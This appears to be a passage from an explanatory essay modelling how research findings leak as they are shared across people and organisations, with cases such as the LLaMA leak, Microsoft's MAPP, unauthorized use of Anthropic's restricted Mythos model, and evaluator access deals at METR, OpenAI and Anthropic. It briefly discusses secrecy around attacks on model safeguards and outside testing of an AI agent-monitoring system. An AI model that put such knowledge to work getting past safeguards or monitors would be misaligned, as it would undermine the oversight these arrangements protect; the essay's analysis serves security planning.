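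In the same report, RAND considers a model's architecture, the design that exists before training begins, harder to protect than its weights, partly because an engineer can carry it out in their head. Many more people also need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. RAND therefore concentrated on weights and left architecture outside the report's scope. Most sensitive safety findings are more like architecture, because they are short and colleagues usually have to understand them to help.

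Some findings can still be put behind an interface that lets people use them without reading them. Suppose three researchers discover an attack on a model's safeguards, and twenty engineers are working on fixes. If the engineers read the attack, 23 people know it, and at an illustrative *p* of 1% the chance of a leak is 21%. The researchers could instead build a tool that runs the attack against each proposed fix and reports only whether it succeeded. Four people would then have access to the attack, including one administrator who can open the tool, and the chance of a leak would be 3.9%. The engineers may work more slowly because they can't see why a fix failed. They could also learn something about the attack by testing many variations, so the company would need to limit and record the tests.

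This wouldn't work as well for the team of four. The specialist could test whether a model trained with the new method behaves as intended, without learning how the team made it. That might reveal that the method has failed, but the specialist would have to read the method to find a mistake in it.

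## Access rules across several organisations

The team of four also wanted a second laboratory to replicate its training method. That laboratory has its own servers, administrators and suppliers, so a copy of the method there could leak no matter how careful the first laboratory is. Sharing a finding with another organisation therefore adds more risk than the extra people who learn it would add on their own.

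### Every organisation adds a store

Let *m* be the number of organisations that keep a copy of the finding, each with its own shared-failure probability, *c*. If the stores are equally secure and fail independently, the earlier formula needs only one change:

1. All m stores stay secure with probability (1 − c)^m.
2. All n holders, wherever they work, keep the finding with probability (1 − p)^n.
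3. The finding leaks with probability 1 − (1 − c)^m × (1 − p)^n.

If, for illustration, *p* is 1% and *c* is 2% per organisation, the chance of a leak is 27.5% when thirty people in one organisation know the finding, and 33.1% when the same thirty people are spread over five organisations. The extra 5.6 percentage points come entirely from the four extra stores.

With these figures, opening a new store adds about as much risk as telling two more people, because *c* is twice *p*. The effect is modest for a group of thirty but large for a small group. For example, the chance of a leak is 11.4% for ten people in one organisation and 26% for ten people spread across ten organisations.

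Partners also differ in how well they protect the finding. As an illustration, if four organisations each have a *c* of 1%, there is a 3.9% chance that at least one of them suffers a breach. Adding a fifth with a *c* of 10% raises this to 13.5%. The least secure partner can therefore add more risk than all the others combined, and the laboratory that owns the finding usually knows less about that partner's servers than about its own.

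If the partners all rent space from the same cloud provider, a single breach of that provider may expose all their stores. The formula then overstates the chance of a leak because it counts one shared risk as several separate ones.

Outside evaluators, who test AI companies' models and safety practices, are one kind of partner with a store of its own. The nonprofit METR works with several developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run up charges on public models, and that other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data in May. In its list of *Updates*, METR says it believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. The incidents show that people try to get into an evaluator's systems as well as the developers', though they don't give a value for *c*.

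### What a wider group can find

More organisations can also bring expertise that one organisation lacks, and may notice mistakes that its own staff all overlook.

Suppose the training method has a serious flaw, and finding it is worth 500 units. Each person who checks has a 20% chance of spotting it, as in the earlier example, but each organisation has a 30% chance of a blind spot that hides the flaw from everyone who works there. A leak does 1,000 units of harm, and *p* and *c* are 1% and 2% as before. All of these values are illustrative. The table divides thirty people equally among different numbers of organisations.

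| Organisations | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 69.9% | 74 |
| 2 | 29.0% | 89.5% | 158 |
| 3 | 30.4% | 94.7% | 170 |
| 5 | 33.1% | 97.4% | 155 |
| 10 | 39.6% | 98.5% | 97 |

Adding a second organisation helps by far the most, raising the chance of finding the flaw by almost 20 percentage points and the risk of a leak by 1.4. A third is still worth including, but by the fifth, the risk from the extra stores outweighs the benefit of the extra viewpoints.

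The gain from involving more organisations depends on whether they miss different flaws. AI companies hire from the same universities and from each other, and rely on many of the same tests. If they would all miss the same flaw, the extra organisations add only risk. So the team has more to gain from a partner that works differently from its own laboratory than from one that is only well regarded.

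### One large project or several

The same formula is also relevant to proposals to merge the leading Western companies' efforts into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters expect a single project to be easier to protect. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, sets out both sides of the question, but it is about the theft of model weights, not research findings.

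The argument for a single project is that it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and closer ties to the US government would give it access to the government's best protection.

However, a single project would be a more tempting target and might provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. It could also be so large that it had more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did together. The government could supply or require strong security at several companies without merging them, so some of the security advantage doesn't depend on a merger.

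Whether a merger reduces the risk of a leak depends partly on whether the projects hold the same secret. Suppose there are five projects, each with an illustrative 2% chance of a breach (*c*). If all five hold the same secret, the chance that it leaks from at least one of them is 9.6%. A merged project is safer if its own *c* is below 9.6%, so it would still be safer if attackers' greater interest made a breach four times as likely. If the projects hold five different secrets, separate breaches expose 0.1 secrets on average. A breach of a merged project would expose all five, so merging lowers that average only if the merged project's *c* is below 2%.

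Model weights are closer to the first situation, since a thief who wants a leading model may be satisfied with any of several similar ones. A finding that only one laboratory has made, such as the team's training method, is closer to the second. Merging five laboratories would do little to protect it and could expose it to many more colleagues. If the number of people who could open it rose from 30 to 150, the risk from people alone would rise from 26% to 78% at an illustrative *p* of 1%.

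Forethought concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably make weights harder to steal, but that attackers would try harder, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. It expects a merger to do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. It tentatively thinks a merger would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. Part of that worry is that wrongdoing would be easier to keep secret, because with no competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose it.

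### Leaks through partners and contractors

Restricted material has got out after organisations shared it with selected outsiders. Three well-known cases from 2023 to 2026 involved models or software flaws rather than research findings, so they show how sharing can fail but are no basis for estimating how often a finding would leak.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry, and approved applications one by one. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it couldn't get back the files people had already downloaded. It defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness, and in July it let nearly anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

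Checking applicants individually can lower *p*, but it doesn't limit *n*. If a company approves 1,000 people and each has only a 0.1% chance of passing the files on (illustrative figures), there is still a 63% chance that at least one will. Each recipient also keeps a copy on a computer that the company doesn't control.

The second case is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at about the time the fixes came out. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the details had leaked from the programme. The timing suggested that a member company might have leaked them, but didn't prove it. A researcher had demonstrated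 an attack on SharePoint at a contest in May, and attackers can also find flaws themselves.

The following month, Microsoft reduced what some members could leak without ending their membership. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get code demonstrating how an attack works. Instead, they would get a general written description at the same time as the public fix.

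The change also addresses a risk that the formula handles badly. An employee who is legally obliged to pass information to a government has a close to 100% chance of disclosing it, even if they are entirely trustworthy. A laboratory choosing a partner abroad therefore has to consider what the partner's government can demand, as well as how careful the partner's staff are.

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose draft announcement Anthropic had earlier left in a public data store. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it could carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that a small group from a private online channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The group reportedly used an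 Anthropic contractor's access, not that of any named partner.

Bloomberg reported that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Its source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. Nothing in the report suggests that the group obtained the weights. Being able to use a model is less serious than being able to copy it, because a company can switch off access once it notices.

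The case shows why counting only the partners can make *m* too low. If five partners each give two suppliers access to the restricted material, there are fifteen organisations to protect instead of five. At an illustrative *c* of 2%, the chance that at least one suffers a breach is then 26% rather than 9.6%.

### Labels that go with a document

When people in several organisations exchange sensitive information, each needs to know who else they may share it with. Computer security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of coloured labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. In *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2022), FIRST presents version 2.0 as a way to encourage more sharing of potentially sensitive information.

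The definitions in the table follow two reference articles, *System for classifying sensitive information* and doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol*. The last column adds the part of the leak formula that the sender can still count.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What the sender can count |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Named recipients, or the people present at a meeting | People |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Organisations |
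| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Only the organisations told directly |
| GREEN | A wider community, but not the public | Neither |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Neither |

If the team sends its training method to the second laboratory under RED, the team still decides who learns the method. Under AMBER+STRICT, the second laboratory decides which of its own staff need to know. This is often sensible, since the laboratory knows who could replicate the method, but the team can no longer calculate *n*.

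Suppose a laboratory shares a finding with four others and expects six people at each of the five to learn it, thirty in total. If twenty people at each turn out to need it, *n* is 100. With *p* at 1% and *c* at 2% again (both illustrative), the chance of a leak is 67% instead of 33%. The first laboratory could ask the other four to limit how many people they tell, or to each keep an access list.

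The labels are only instructions and don't physically stop a recipient from forwarding a document. The first version of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, since superseded, made the sender responsible for checking that recipients understood the rules. Recipients needed explicit permission from the original source to share more widely. Labels mostly prevent accidents, such as a colleague forwarding a report because it looked routine. They do little to stop someone who has decided to leak, and nothing to prevent theft.

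### A steward for a hazardous result

Biosecurity has one of the few working examples of several organisations controlling access to a research finding. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could redesign toxic proteins to get past the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Their result resembles a working attack on a model's safeguards, since it shows that a protection fails and could help someone get around it.

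Microsoft had to tell the DNA companies about the weakness so that they could fix it. Microsoft lists collaborators from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months and distributed a fix to DNA synthesis companies around the world. The team's paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

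The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that *Science* had rejected an earlier version of the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent people with bad intentions from replicating it. The solution was to publish the paper and place the sensitive material with IBBIS, which decides person by person how much to share. This was the first time *Science* had used tiered access.

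IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they are. Applicants explain who they are and why they need the material, and if IBBIS approves them, they sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk has fallen, and another organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz relates the project to the wider dilemma of knowledge that can be used both to heal and to harm.

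A separate body has less at stake in deciding who gets access than the researchers, who may want their work to be widely read or may refuse a rival who could find a mistake in it. It also gives applicants one place to go, even if the researchers change jobs.

The number of holders still grows. Suppose a steward approves twenty readers at the start of each year, and nobody ever stops being a holder. After five years, 100 readers will have held the material for a total of 300 person-years. Even at an illustrative *p* of 0.1% a year, the chance that at least one of them has leaked it is 26%. This is why the power to lift restrictions matters. Once the fix is in place everywhere, the steward can release the material and stop protecting it.

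NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends a similar approach for software, with tighter access to riskier tools. NTI, a nonprofit, points out that managing access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. This is harder with a finding, because a steward can log each use of a program that runs on its own servers but can't log when readers use what they have read.

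### Sharing between competitors

The companies best placed to use a safety finding often compete with the company that made it. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to these models.

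An attack on safeguards is well suited to this kind of agreement because the same attack may work on several companies' models, and each company has to fix its own. The attack also needs to stay secret only until the fixes are ready, as with embargoes on software flaws.

Suppose six developers each tell five engineers about an attack, and *p* and *c* are an illustrative 1% and 2% a year. That makes thirty holders and six stores. The chance of a leak over a full year is about 34%. If every developer can fix its model within a month, the chance of a leak before then is 3.5%. Telling only one of the six developers would reduce the risk further, but it would leave the other five's models open to anyone who found the attack independently.

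The forum is a much worse fit for the cheaper training method, because its members are the people from whom the team most wants to keep the finding. Each would save money by using it. A confidentiality agreement could stop a rival from publishing the method, but it would be hard to prove that the method hadn't influenced the rival's engineers. The team could still warn the others that a type of alignment research tends to produce such by-products, but a hint may be all that a capable group needs, as Bostrom observed of idea hazards.

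If one company's capability tests show that its model can break into well-defended networks, the other companies have good reason to test theirs. The company can warn them without sharing the test results or explaining how it trained the model. A forum can therefore share the part of a finding that other members need to act on and leave out anything that would help them compete.

### METR's rules for other companies' secrets

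An outside evaluator avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't sell a competing model. But it may learn the secrets of several companies that do. METR, for example, is in a similar position to Conjecture's coordinator, who knew about every secret project in the company.

Suppose four developers each have a *c* of 2%, and an evaluator with the same *c* keeps sensitive notes on all of them. Each developer's risk of a breach roughly doubles, to 4%. There is also now a 2% chance that a single breach exposes all four developers, which would otherwise take four separate break-ins.

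METR tries to prevent this by limiting what each of its own staff knows. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it has six levels of confidentiality, which staff mark on documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember them. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see its output. Staff refer to each such model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also makes a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open.

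The rules also cover less obvious accidental leaks. A calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what an employee knows. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" can hint at which models METR does have access to, because people will notice when it declines to say the same about another model.

New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. A log like this could supply some of the missing data on accidental leaks.

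These measures reduce how much any one person or break-in can expose. The evaluator's directors will still know which companies they work with, and people can easily remember a one-sentence finding when they move to another project.

### Access without a copy

Auditors sometimes need to see material that a company is unwilling to send them. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes giving auditors access to model weights in secure reading rooms, like those that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use, to reduce the risk of a leak. Visitors hand in their phones at the door, and the material stays in the room.

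A reading room adds people to *n* without adding a store to *m*. Suppose thirty people at a company know a finding and six evaluators need to see it. With *p* at 1% and *c* at 2%, again as illustrative values, the chance of a leak rises from 27.5% to 31.8% if the evaluators read it on the company's machines. If they keep a copy on their own systems, it rises to 33.1%, or to 38.6% if *c* for those systems is 10%. A reading room is therefore most useful when the visitors' own security is poor, and it protects long documents and code much better than it protects ideas.

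OpenAI used this kind of arrangement between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

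On 15 October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

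Accounts differ on what Anthropic withholds. That CNA article, which carries a Reuters report, says METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications.

If METR may not see the architecture, *n*, the number of people who know that secret, stays the same, but METR can't assess any risk that depends on it. If METR may see the architecture but not publish it, *n* rises by up to six. A company can use both methods, withholding the secrets that an evaluator doesn't need and restricting publication of those it does.

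Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers with different rules. The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations and needs approval to publish. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights to the middle tier but much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Starting with limited access lets the company learn how reliable a partner is before sharing more, although a few months without a leak are weak evidence of a low *p*.

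OpenAI expanded its own programme in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. In an NPR report carried by the radio station WXPR, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her complaint is reasonable if the aim is to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the risk of leaks also gives OpenAI a good reason to keep outsiders out of Slack, where an intruder found details of GPT-4 in 2023.

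### Who decides what to publish

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, another Reuters report, says that the precautions under discussion in October included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at a second at the same time.

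The second rule would keep any one evaluator from holding two companies' current secrets, but it would also make the companies harder to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Under a strict ban, different people would have to do that work at each company and combine only their conclusions. The drawback of an observer in the room is that employees may not speak frankly in front of a colleague who reports to management. This would be a particular worry at OpenAI after it dismissed the three safety researchers.

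The harder dispute is about redactions, the passages a company removes before publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms under which it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

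The terms were tighter for the July pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. Redacting a report only keeps the information from spreading further, since the evaluators already know what was removed.

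Later agreements let readers learn more about what is missing. Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which gives readers a reason to discount a conclusion whose evidence they can't see.

Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the company's AI progress in a report of 5 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The report came from a separate investigation that began before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. For about eleven weeks, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed employees to learn how quickly its AI systems were improving. It estimated that progress was about twice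 as fast as a year earlier and that much of the speed-up came from the AI itself.

The finding is sensitive in the same way as the team's training method. The public has a strong interest in knowing that AI development is accelerating, but explaining the cause could help other developers accelerate too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive and that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

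Those two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because the same redaction protects the public from a faster race and Anthropic from its competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In the four-company exercise earlier in the year, by contrast, METR could state that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in its report.

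Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

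A reviewer chosen by neither the company nor the evaluator could check a disputed redaction by reading the full text on the company's premises. The reviewer could then publish only a judgement on whether the missing passages were dangerous or merely embarrassing. This would add one holder but no new place where the text is stored. At an illustrative *p* of 1%, the extra holder would raise the risk of a leak by at most one percentage point.
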